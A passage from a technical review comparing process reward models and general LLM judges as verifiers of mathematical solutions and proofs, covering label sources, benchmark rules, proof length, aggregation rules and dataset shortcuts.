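### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from all three sources. They used Qwen2.5-72B, a general chat model, to check the same 860,000 solutions they had labelled with rollouts. The table gives balanced F1 on ProcessBench.

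| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge, same new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

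Only the labels differ between the second and third rows, so these give the most direct comparison. Rollout labels worked better on grade-school problems, but the judge's labels doubled the score on OlympiadBench. Human labels did best overall with the least data, although PRM800K also contains different solutions.

On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the new rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the one trained on the judge's labels. This would be expected if it had learned from failed continuations to reject valid steps in hard problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite fault, accepting 93.8% of the sound solutions but locating only 7.4% of the errors. Its training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, where a model can more often recover from a mistake, so the labels may explain this fault too.

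Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter hard labels, which required more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct. Performance fell as they raised the requirement. The most lenient rule, one success out of eight, worked best even though it marks more flawed steps as correct than the stricter rules do.

A PRM trained on rollout labels is more likely to miss an error when the final answer is right. On Omni-MATH, the published rates imply that the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 27 of the 500 flawed solutions with wrong answers (5.4%) and 3 of the 259 with right answers (1.2%). For the PRM trained on PRM800K, the rates were 30.6% and 28.2%. Both PRMs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the training data explains the difference.

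Some PRMs seem to base their scores mainly on the answer. In four that Zhang and colleagues examined, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, the final step, which usually contains the answer, got the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. In a proof, the final step only repeats the theorem, so a PRM that relies on it has little evidence of whether the proof is correct.

A developer who tested the PRMs only by best-of-N selection would have picked the labels that work worst at finding errors on olympiad problems. When the PRMs chose among eight solutions, the one trained on the new rollout labels picked a correct answer most often (65.9%), followed by those trained on the judge's labels (65.3%) and on human labels (64.9%). The differences are small, and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%.

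### A filter that relies on a general judge

To improve the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels. It did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, so the rollouts made training more efficient but added little accuracy in that experiment.

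The same filter produced the training data for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest PRM on both ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. This PRM's training therefore relied partly on a general LLM judge, yet it outscored that judge on both benchmarks. A trained model can outperform one of its labellers if the other removes many of that labeller's mistakes, and this PRM also started from a model specialised in mathematics.

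The filter makes the training data less useful for proofs. Suppose a solution contains the false claim about $x^2 - x = 6$ and the judge catches it. The rollouts label the step correct, so the labels conflict and the filter discards the solution. As a result, the PRM trains on few examples of errors that leave the final answer intact. If the judge misses the error, the labels match and the false step stays in the data, labelled correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B still located the error in over 60% of the olympiad solutions with right answers, so it learned to recognise many such errors from other examples.

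Gadetsky and colleagues rely on a general model even more heavily. They insert "correct" and "incorrect" marks after the steps of several solutions and measure the probability Qwen2.5-14B assigns to each mark. They then train a PRM, built from the same model, to place the first error where these probabilities are highest, using PRM800K's solutions without their labels or final answers. On ProcessBench, the PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the original model judging each solution separately, with the largest gains on the olympiad subsets. Because the method needs no final answer, researchers could in principle use it on proofs, but its labels can only reflect what the general model already rates as probable.

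### True steps without support

An olympiad grader can reject a step that is true. For example, $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$. A solution can simply state this fact if the problem asks for the remainder when $11^3 - 11$ is divided by 6, which is 0, but stating it earns nothing if the problem asks for a proof of the fact. The proof has to explain why it is true, such as by showing that $n^3 - n = (n-1)n(n+1)$ is a product of three consecutive numbers, one of which is divisible by 3 and at least one of which is even.

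A verifier can't learn the difference between a true step and a justified one from rollouts, because continuations from a true claim tend to reach the right answer whether or not the solution justifies it. Nor can it learn this well from human labels on answer-based solutions. The PRM800K annotators mainly judged whether a step was correct and reasonable on the way to an answer, and in that setting a solver may use a known fact without proving it. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on this data, they merged the "positive" and "neutral" labels, so it learned to separate bad steps from all the others, with no category for a true step that needs an argument.

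The benchmarks also differ on this point, since ProcessBench overlooks a missing justification if the solution remains valid, while Hard2Verify's stricter rules do not.

Unjustified assumptions are common in proofs. Before Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues filtered their data, these made up 21.3% of first failures, more than any other class, although some of the steps counted were probably sound.

General judges make the same mistake, as Seed-OSS-36B did when it accepted errors on Hard2Verify. Their advantage is that the user can state the standard of justification in the prompt. A scoring PRM takes no instructions, so the user can't change the standard it learned from its training labels.

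### What length does to a sound proof

A PRM usually rejects a proof if any step scores below the threshold. If it wrongly rejects each sound step with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a sound proof with $n$ steps passes with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, about 60% of sound ten-step proofs pass ($0.95^{10}$). The table gives this share for other lengths and error rates.

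| Sound steps wrongly rejected | 5 steps | 10 steps | 14 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 87% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 49% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 23% | 12% |

Sound GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench average about five steps, Hard2Verify's solutions about nine and LeanPRM's proofs about 14. Each extra step gives a verifier another chance to reject sound work, so an error rate that does modest harm on school problems can make it reject half of all sound proofs. To pass 90% of sound ten-step proofs, a verifier can wrongly reject only about 1% of steps.

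Length also makes errors harder to locate. If the first error is in step 6, the verifier gets credit only if it accepts all five steps before it, which happens 77% of the time when $\varepsilon = 5\%$. Even a verifier that always flagged the error itself would fail in almost a quarter of such cases, because it would reject an earlier step.

A verifier's mistakes aren't independent, so the formula underestimates how often it accepts whole solutions, as it did for the larger Qwen PRM on Hard2Verify. The gap is wider for GPT-5, which accepted 94.4% of correct steps. The formula predicts that it would accept 60% of whole solutions, but it accepted 85.7%. Its false alarms must have been concentrated in a few solutions, many of which probably contained a real error elsewhere. Long proofs therefore seem to reduce a good judge's accuracy less than its error rate on single steps would suggest.

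### Making a PRM harder to satisfy

PRMs also accept many wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, blame unbalanced training data, since most of the steps in PRM800K are correct even though most of the solutions are wrong. The usual loss is calculated separately for each step, so a model can do fairly well by favouring the label "correct". This may not be the whole explanation, because the PRM they started from, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained on the filtered labels, not on PRM800K.

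Their method, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps after the same beginning, one correct and one incorrect. If the scores are $r^+$ and $r^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+ - r^-)}},$$

which falls as the correct step's lead grows. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers took a later step from the same solution and treated it as a wrong next step, which brought the total to about 220,000. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for instance, writing down the root before simplifying the equation counts as wrong, even if the root is right.

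This comes close to teaching a PRM to reject unsupported claims, but the two differ because a step that comes early can still be obvious, and a step in its proper place can lack support.

On PRMBench, PRISM cut the share of incorrect steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. The share of correct steps that it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Balanced accuracy rose from 63.0 to 70.1, so the PRM became stricter and also better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

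If these rates held and the verifier's mistakes were independent, the length formula implies that a sound ten-step proof would pass 64% of the time before PRISM and 26% after. A ten-step proof with one wrong step would pass 47% of the time before and 14% after. If half the submitted proofs were sound, the share of accepted proofs that were sound would rise from 58% to 65%, but the verifier would then reject about three quarters of the sound proofs.

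Agrawal and colleagues argue that this trade is worthwhile in best-of-N selection. Let $p$ be the share of sound candidates, $\alpha$ the share of flawed ones that the verifier accepts and $\beta$ the share of sound ones that it rejects. With many candidates, the selected one is sound with probability

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

If the verifier never rejects a sound candidate ($\beta = 0$) but accepts some flawed ones, the chance that the selected candidate is sound stays below 1 however many candidates there are. If it never accepts a flawed candidate ($\alpha = 0$), that chance is 1, and rejecting sound candidates only means that the system needs more candidates. They conclude that wrong rejections merely slow the search, but by their formula this holds only when $\alpha = 0$. If 20% of candidates are sound ($p = 0.2$) and the verifier accepts 40% of flawed ones ($\alpha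 = 0.4$), the selected candidate is sound 38% of the time when $\beta = 0$ and 24% when $\beta = 0.5$. For long proofs, where both kinds of mistake are common, wrong rejections also make the final choice worse.

PRISM's results are less favourable on ProcessBench than on PRMBench. On OlympiadBench, the last version that Agrawal and colleagues report located more errors than the original PRM (58.5% against 54.6%) but accepted fewer sound solutions (72.6% against 85.5%), and balanced F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. (The paper swaps the headings for these two rates.) On GSM8K and MATH, balanced F1 changed by less than a point. They did not test PRISM on a benchmark made up mainly of proofs.

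### Rules that reward leaving a step out

Multiplying step scores can also favour a proof with a gap. The product favours short solutions because removing a step raises it if the other scores stay the same. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) gives the example of four steps scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. (This is not the Zheng who led the work on ProcessBench.) Deleting the third step raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65. The geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ scores, rises only from 0.82 to 0.87.

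A real PRM rescores the shortened solution and may detect the gap. To test this, Zheng took sets of 32 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, deleted a necessary step from one solution, and put the damaged copy back among the candidates. In all 14 comparisons (seven scoring models on two problem sets), the product switched to the damaged copy more often than the geometric mean did, by an average of 9.9 percentage points. Eleven of the differences were statistically significant.

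For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the effect was small. The product switched in 12 of 397 GSM8K cases and the geometric mean in 7. On MATH, the counts were 17 and 11 of 302. Neither difference was significant, and the two rules picked right answers from the undamaged sets almost equally often. Deleting a needed step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one, so the models' scores did reflect some gaps.

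The test contains no open-ended proofs, where an omitted step would matter more. The geometric mean isn't an obvious remedy there either, because a single fatal error in a long proof can barely lower it. A 20-step proof with nineteen steps scored 0.99 and one scored 0.10 has a geometric mean of 0.88, slightly above a five-step proof with every step scored 0.87. The product and the minimum would both rank the short proof higher.

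Zhang and colleagues found that the best rule for turning step scores into a solution score depends on the labels. For their PRMs trained on rollouts, the last step's score alone worked best, because it estimates the chance of success given all the steps so far. For PRMs trained on human or judge labels, the product and the minimum worked better. The three rules gave almost the same accuracy for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (64.1% to 64.5%), so the pattern isn't universal.

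### Human labels do not remove the fall

Rollout labels can't be the only reason PRMs lose accuracy on harder mathematics, because a PRM trained on human labels loses accuracy too. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels lost 24 points of balanced F1, while the one trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions lost 54. Qwen2.5-72B, prompted as a judge without PRM training, also lost 24. Harder problems alone may account for a fall of about 24 points, which would leave about 30 that the rollout labels could explain.

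Performance keeps falling on open-ended proofs, where Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' PRM800K verifier did poorly even though it was trained without rollout labels. Its main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. This suggests that proof length wasn't the main cause, because false alarms on individual steps would have made it reject too many proofs. It may have applied too lenient a standard of justification, or it may have failed to follow the mathematics. Length is a more plausible explanation for the Qwen PRMs, which rejected about half of the sound solutions on Hard2Verify.

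## Solving ability and reasoning before the verdict

Poor step labels help explain why PRMs do badly on proofs, but general judges do better without any training on step labels. The best judges also reason at length before giving a verdict and are better at solving maths problems. Written reasoning clearly helps, because the same model checks proofs better when it reasons for longer. The evidence on solving ability is less consistent. Models that are better at solving problems reject more flawed proofs, but some also reject more sound ones, and training a model to solve problems doesn't always make it a better checker.

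### The same judge with more time to think

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5 and OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models label every step in Hard2Verify at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Balanced F1 rose from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort for gpt-oss-120B, and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3%, which implies an increase from about 76 to 85.8.

A PRM has no reasoning-effort setting, because it computes all its scores in one pass over the solution. The best PRM on this task, UniversalPRM-7B, scored 60.3, about level with gpt-oss-20B at low effort. The lead of almost 11 points that gpt-oss-20B has at high effort therefore comes from longer reasoning. But UniversalPRM-7B is an exception among PRMs, and Alibaba's larger PRM scored only 35.5, far below either gpt-oss model at low effort. The rule about dependent steps also favours the judges on this task,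 so longer reasoning can't account for their whole lead over PRMs.

Repeating a short check did not have the same effect. Pandit and colleagues collected 32 low-effort answers from gpt-oss-20B for each solution, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took the majority verdict on each step. The score stayed close to that of a single low-effort answer, however many they drew. They suggest that a verifier has to work through the steps in order, so it gains more from extra time than from several short attempts.

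The voting rule may matter too, since a majority vote discards an error that only a few runs catch. In Huang and colleagues' tests, pessimistic verification, which counts every objection, gained much more from repeated runs than majority voting did.

### PRMs that write out their reasoning

Zhao and colleagues measured how much a PRM gains from reasoning by training two 7-billion-parameter versions on the same 23,000 examples, all from MATH problems. One version immediately answered yes or no for each step and averaged 60.0 on ProcessBench. The other, GenPRM, wrote a rationale and ran a short program before answering, and it averaged 75.2. Averaging eight checks of each step raised this to 80.5.

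Most of the gain came from reasoning in words. With eight checks, a version trained only on written reasoning scored 78.8, compared with 69.6 for one trained only on programs.

The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) gives GenPRM's eight-check scores for each subset. The table compares them with those of the best scoring PRM and of QwQ-32B, the finished version of Alibaba's preview reasoning model, prompted as a judge.

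| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 85.1 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.2 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

GenPRM-7B did worse than the much larger scoring PRM on grade-school problems but beat it by four to six points on the other subsets. GenPRM-32B trailed QwQ-32B by five points on GSM8K and led it by three on Omni-MATH. On problems with final answers, generative PRMs have closed most of the gap to QwQ-32B, and they compare best on hard problems. They still trail o1-mini, which averaged 87.9.

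Much of GenPRM's skill comes from general models. Zhao and colleagues built it from reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and used QwQ-32B to write the rationales for its training data. When Feng and colleagues prompted the same starting models as judges, without further training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.0 and the 32-billion one averaged 76.7. With a single check, GenPRM scored 75.2 and 77.6 at those sizes. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but PRM training seems to have added about 22 points to the small model and only about one to the large one.

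Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, needed even less data. They had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 of its written checks, covering about 8,000 steps, in which every verdict matched the human label. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on these checks to produce ThinkPRM-14B. For comparison, they trained the same starting model as a scoring PRM on all 712,000 labels in their PRM800K training set. ThinkPRM beat the scoring PRM by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. The lead reached 15 points on 200 Omni-MATH cases where the researchers prompted ThinkPRM to recheck its work. When the two verifiers selected answers to MATH problems, ThinkPRM helped mainly on the harder levels.

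Part of what ThinkPRM learned was when to stop. Before training, the starting models often ran out of space, repeated themselves or tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. One problem asked for the value of

$$1+\cfrac{1}{1+\cfrac{2}{1+\cfrac{1}{1+\cdots}}},$$

in which the numerators alternate between 1 and 2. The answer is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.414. The untrained 14-billion-parameter judge correctly found an algebraic mistake in step 6 of the solution. It then miscalculated the value as 2.414, began to doubt its own correct algebra and got stuck in a loop. More thinking therefore helps only if the model can use it well. On the Omni-MATH cases, the untrained judge's score fell once its checks passed 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

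Khalifa and colleagues also compared one long check with several independent ones that used the same total number of tokens. The two worked about equally well for selecting answers to MATH problems, though separate checks were sometimes slightly better. This differs from the result on Hard2Verify, perhaps because the MATH problems were easier or the researchers averaged probabilities instead of counting votes.

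Neither team tested its verifier on open-ended proofs, and *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* lists no Hard2Verify score for GenPRM. The closest evidence comes from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, whose PRM800K verifier also reasons before its verdict but did poorly on proofs. Reasoning alone doesn't make a small verifier reliable on proofs if it was trained to check school-level solutions.

### Are better mathematicians better judges?

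Pandit and colleagues ranked the judges by how well they labelled steps, and the order roughly matched the models' ability to solve very hard problems. They suggest that a verifier may need a minimum level of solving ability. But they don't give a correlation figure, and strong solvers also tend to be newer and better at following instructions, so we can't tell from the ranking whether solving ability is the cause.

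*AdvancedMathBench* provides a more precise comparison. Ten models, one of them at two reasoning settings, wrote proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems and judged 91 existing proofs of the same problems. The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank at writing proofs and its rank at judging them, and $n = 11$ is the number of entries. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. (The formula is exact only when there are no ties, and these data have one.) The table shows six of the eleven entries. A rejection counts only if the judge also gave sound reasons.

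| Model | Proof-writing score | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | 62.1 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5% | 63.0% | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 99.5% | 41.4% | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.7 | 95.9% | 32.5% | 48.5 |
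| Correlation with proof writing, all entries | | −0.492 | 0.784 | 0.214 |

Models that wrote better proofs rejected more of the invalid proofs, but they scored hardly any better overall as judges. GPT-5.5 wrote the best proofs but accepted barely half of the valid proofs it judged. It was also too strict on the rest of VerifierBench.

With eleven entries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation with rejecting invalid proofs does. The weak correlation with balanced F1 also depends heavily on GPT-5.5, which supplies two of the entries. Without them, it rises to 0.61 and the correlation with rejecting invalid proofs falls to 0.64, so the large difference between the two published figures comes mainly from one strict model.

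This makes the results easier to reconcile with those from Hard2Verify, where the general judges differed mainly in how many incorrect steps they rejected. On both benchmarks, models that were better at solving maths problems were also better at rejecting errors. Whether they were better judges overall depended on how often they rejected correct work.

### Solving a problem and judging its solutions

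Feng and colleagues looked for the same link problem by problem. They had four models solve the ProcessBench problems and judge the benchmark's solutions to them. The table shows how often each model judged solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself and when it had not.

| Model | Problem solved | Problem not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 31% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78% | 61% |
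| QwQ-32B | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 69% |

All four models judged solutions more accurately on problems they could solve. Part of this link must come from difficulty, since harder problems are usually harder to check as well. The gap was much smaller for the three reasoning models, which still judged most solutions correctly on problems they had failed to solve.

When a problem has a final answer, a good solver can also check a solution by working out the answer and comparing the two. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving each model its own solution for reference. Qwen2.5-32B's balanced F1 rose from 59.8 to 83.2 on GSM8K but only from 35.7 to 37.4 on Omni-MATH, where it had solved just 40% of the problems. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when given their own solutions, perhaps because they already work through the problem while checking. This method is less useful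 for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

Training experiments are a better test of whether solving ability causes better checking, but their results conflict. Training a model to solve problems raised its ProcessBench score in Feng and colleagues' study but lowered it slightly in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' study. Both studies used the same benchmark, so the difference between proofs and final answers can't fully explain the conflict.

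Any explanation for the studies' different results is conjecture, because neither study varied the factors that might be responsible. The most plausible explanation is that Feng and colleagues' base model had more left to learn than Qwen3-4B. Model size may also matter, since only the largest of Chen and colleagues' three models clearly gained from practice at solving problems.

A difference in the amount of training seems a less likely explanation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained their solver on 32,000 problems, counting repeats. If each of Feng and colleagues' batches held 256 problems, their model's sharp early rise took only about 20,000 problems.

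The output format is another possible cause, because the solver's training rewarded only final answers. Comparing only the readable answers from before and after training would help show whether the solver had become worse at checking or only at writing step labels.

### Checking one's own proofs

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions in Hard2Verify, so Pandit and colleagues could also test how well each model judges its own work. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps it had written and 85.1% of those by GPT-5. Both Gemini and GPT-5 were worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may be harder to find, rather than Gemini being blind to its own mistakes. All three judges caught Claude's errors most easily.

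Pandit and colleagues then compared, for each problem, the share of steps a model wrote correctly with the share on which its verdicts matched the human labels. For all three models, the share of matching verdicts was higher on most problems. They conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it, so a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model whose work it checks.

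The comparison favours checking, so this result is less encouraging for small verifiers than it looks. A verifier that accepts every step needs no skill to agree with the human labels as often as the steps are correct. Llama-3.3-70B accepted nine tenths of the incorrect steps and still agreed with about 61% of all the human labels, when 58% of the steps were correct.

The judges' scores on whole solutions are better evidence that a small verifier can check a stronger model's work. On this task, gpt-oss-20B had a balanced F1 of 83.3, about ten points higher than Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models that wrote the proofs. Training on proofs has also made other small verifiers more accurate, as has using a varied set of prompts.

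Results from Feng and colleagues suggest that a verifier becomes unreliable on problems it can almost never solve. They had QwQ-32B write 64 solutions to each of several contest problems and then judge them. On twelve of the hardest, only 18 of its 768 solutions had the right answer. It accepted 6 of those 18 and 168 of the 750 wrong ones, so only about 3% of the solutions it accepted were right. The sample of right solutions is small, and a model checking its own work may repeat the mistakes it made when solving.

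## How much of the gap comes from the tests themselves

The benchmark scores also depend on how strictly people labelled the proofs, what patterns the test data contain and which models the researchers chose to compare, and none of the explanations so far accounts for this. Some of these factors exaggerate the judges' lead over PRMs and others hide part of it. These factors can't explain GPT-5's 32-point lead over the best PRM on Hard2Verify, but they could explain several smaller leads.

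### One true step under two rules

Suppose a problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ it is true that $2^n > n^2$. A model solves it in four steps:

1. Of the numbers from 1 to 4, only $n = 1$ works.
2. $n = 5$ works, since $32 > 25$.
3. Every larger $n$ works too.
4. The answer is therefore $n = 1$ and every $n \ge 5$.

Every line is true, but step 3 gives no reason. ProcessBench (Zheng et al.) counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, so an annotator could accept all four steps. Annotators for Hard2Verify (Pandit et al.) had to reject any unfounded logical leap and everything that depends on it, so they would reject steps 3 and 4.

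| Verifier's answer | ProcessBench's rule | Hard2Verify's rule |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Right | Wrong |
| First error in step 3 | Wrong | Right |

If step 4 had also left out $n = 1$, the first error would be in step 4 under ProcessBench's rule and in step 3 under Hard2Verify's. A strict verifier would then lose credit on ProcessBench for marking step 3 as the first error.

Other benchmarks define errors differently. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses proofs by GPT-4o in which experts marked the first step that causes a material break. When they disagreed about a step, they had to decide whether it was recoverable. Step 3 is probably recoverable, because if $2^n > n^2$ and $n \ge 5$, then $2^{n+1} > 2n^2 > (n+1)^2$. In LeanPRM, the same sentence can count as correct or as an unjustified assumption, depending on whether Lean accepts the code behind it.

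### Flags that come too early

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that this difference explains most of the 8.1 points by which their LeanPRM verifier trails the PRM800K verifier on ProcessBench. They counted how often the longer-trained LeanPRM verifier flagged a step before the one that ProcessBench marks as the first error, and found 158 cases after 532 updates, 236 after 1,282 and 379 after 1,332. ProcessBench has 2,221 flawed solutions, so the share with an early flag rose from about 7% to 17%.

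They warn that they have not tested this explanation, and that only the last two stages share training data. Even between those two, they switched from unfiltered proofs to the final, filtered set. Of the 221 additional early flags, 143 appeared in the 50 updates after that switch, so the change in data may matter more than the length of training.

The early flags could also be mistakes. Claude Opus 5 had judged many of the flagged steps in the training data to be sound, so the verifier may have learned to reject good steps. At the end of training, it scored 72.6 on ProcessBench, below the untrained model's 74.3, although it had improved on the other four benchmarks. Both explanations fit this result. As Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say, someone would have to read the early flags to find out which is right.

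### What the rules do to the gap

A PRM trained on PRM800K is at a disadvantage under a strict labelling rule, because its training labels followed a more lenient one. This could account for part of the drop in scores from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify. Labelling the same set of proofs under both rules would show how much of the drop comes from the difference in rules.

However, the prompt given to the judges on Hard2Verify also didn't fully explain the annotators' rule. It defined a correct step as one whose content is correct and "logically consistent" with the earlier steps. Step 3 in the example meets that definition, so a judge could follow the prompt and still disagree with the annotators. Stating the full rule might raise the judges' scores and widen the gap, since a scoring PRM can't follow instructions. It might also lower their scores, because strict prompts have made some judges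 reject many sound proofs.

On LeanPRM-Bench, familiarity with the labelling rule favours the dedicated verifier. One proof ends before reaching its conclusion, at step 19, which only introduces a symbol $S$. LeanPRM's rule marks the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect. All four commercial judges accepted all nineteen steps, while the longer-trained verifier rejected the last. The judges should have detected that the proof was unfinished, but their instructions did not specify which step to mark as incorrect.

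In their original runs, all four judges mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. The longer-trained verifier labelled every step correctly in eight of those, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of the eight to such conventions. The main LeanPRM verifier leads Claude Sonnet 5 by only three points on this test, or six proofs, so conventions could explain the whole lead.

### Shortcuts

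A verifier can also score well by using features unrelated to the argument. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on the 292 test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus. They used a small language model to convert each problem and proof into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier on those lists. The classifier judged 75.3% of the proofs correctly, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Another test used a rule that needs no training. It accepts a proof only if the problem does not contain the word "triangle" and the text contains a separator line of three hyphens. This rule was right 65.1% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 (61.4%) and Qwen3-8B (64.4%).

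Both shortcuts work because of how the corpus was made. Language models often get geometry wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which consistently put such lines between sections, wrote correct proofs more often than the other models did.

The "triangle" rule does only slightly better than rejecting every proof. Dekoninck and colleagues report that 36% of the test proofs are correct, so rejecting them all would score about 64%, and the rule judges only about three more proofs correctly. The classifier scores 11 points above that baseline, which is much better evidence of a problem.

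These shortcuts mostly help verifiers trained on the corpus, because a judge that wasn't trained on it cannot learn that a separator line is a good sign. So removing them would probably widen the gap between the best judges and the 8-billion-parameter verifier that Dekoninck and colleagues trained. That verifier scored 83.8% in a single pass, so it must have learned something the simple classifier did not.

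Mahdavi and colleagues' test on contest problems with known answers avoids such shortcuts because each problem has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. It is therefore stronger evidence that training on the corpus mainly changed how strict a judge was.

Other collections have similar patterns. In LeanPRM, about 94% of the proofs of theorems from Lean-Workbook are correct, compared with about 25% of those from NuminaMath. A verifier that recognised the source could judge about 85% of the collection correctly without following any argument. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues prevented this in training by repeating the rarer kind of proof from each source until correct and flawed proofs were equally common.

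A verifier could also score above chance on Hard2Verify by recognising who wrote each solution. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the 200 solutions, and only 4 of those are sound. A verifier that rejected all of Claude's solutions and accepted the rest would reject 68 of the 158 flawed solutions and accept 38 of the 42 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 66.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B got the same score on whole solutions. There is no evidence that it recognises Claude's style, but a score at that level is only weak evidence that it can check the mathematics. The first-error task is less vulnerable, because knowing who wrote a solution doesn't reveal where the error is.

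### Mistakes in the human labels

Mahdavi and colleagues also consider the corpus too noisy for testing the best judges. They report the rate at which two graders agreed, 90.4%, as the accuracy of the human labels, which would leave GPT-OSS-120B, at 87.7%, little room to improve. But each grader is wrong only about 5% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 95%.

If the graders' mistakes were independent of the judges', a judge that is really right with probability $a$ would have a measured accuracy of

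$$0.95a + 0.05(1-a) = 0.05 + 0.9a.$$

The measured gap between any two judges would then be a tenth smaller than the true gap. With majority voting, GPT-5 led the trained verifier by 2.7 points on this test. With perfect labels, that lead would be 3.0 points.

The mistakes in the labels probably aren't independent. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because a grader had overlooked an error. A judge is then marked wrong for catching that error and right for missing it. This lowers the scores of judges that are good at finding errors the most, so cleaner labels would probably widen their lead.

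Labels that describe the error are less reliable than pass-or-fail labels. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, several experts graded the answers to 18 questions. They agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons, but on whether the logic was incorrect in only 66.7%. Labels that mark the first error may be similarly unreliable, which would limit the scores of even the best judges.

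Language models may also have influenced the human labels, which would make the judges look better than they are. Annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* saw models' assessments and predictions of where the first error was, with instructions not to trust them by default. Hard2Verify annotators could use language models as aids. Graders for the Open Proof Corpus received a list of possible problems from o4-mini, without a verdict. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant difference in how often o4-mini's own verdicts agreed with the graders' before and after graders began receiving these lists.

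### Older PRMs against newer judges

In January 2025, seven months before GPT-5 came out, Alibaba released the PRM that scores highest on Hard2Verify. The table compares it with some reasoning models closer to it in age or size. The scores are balanced F1 for finding the first error, both when the researchers asked the judge for it directly and when they took it from the judge's labels for every step.

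| Model | Released | Parameters | Asked directly | From step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | January 2025 | 72 billion | Not applicable | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 45.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | April 2025 | 14 billion | 37.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 30 billion | 50.5 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | August 2025 | 21 billion | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Undisclosed | 69.7 | 75.7 |

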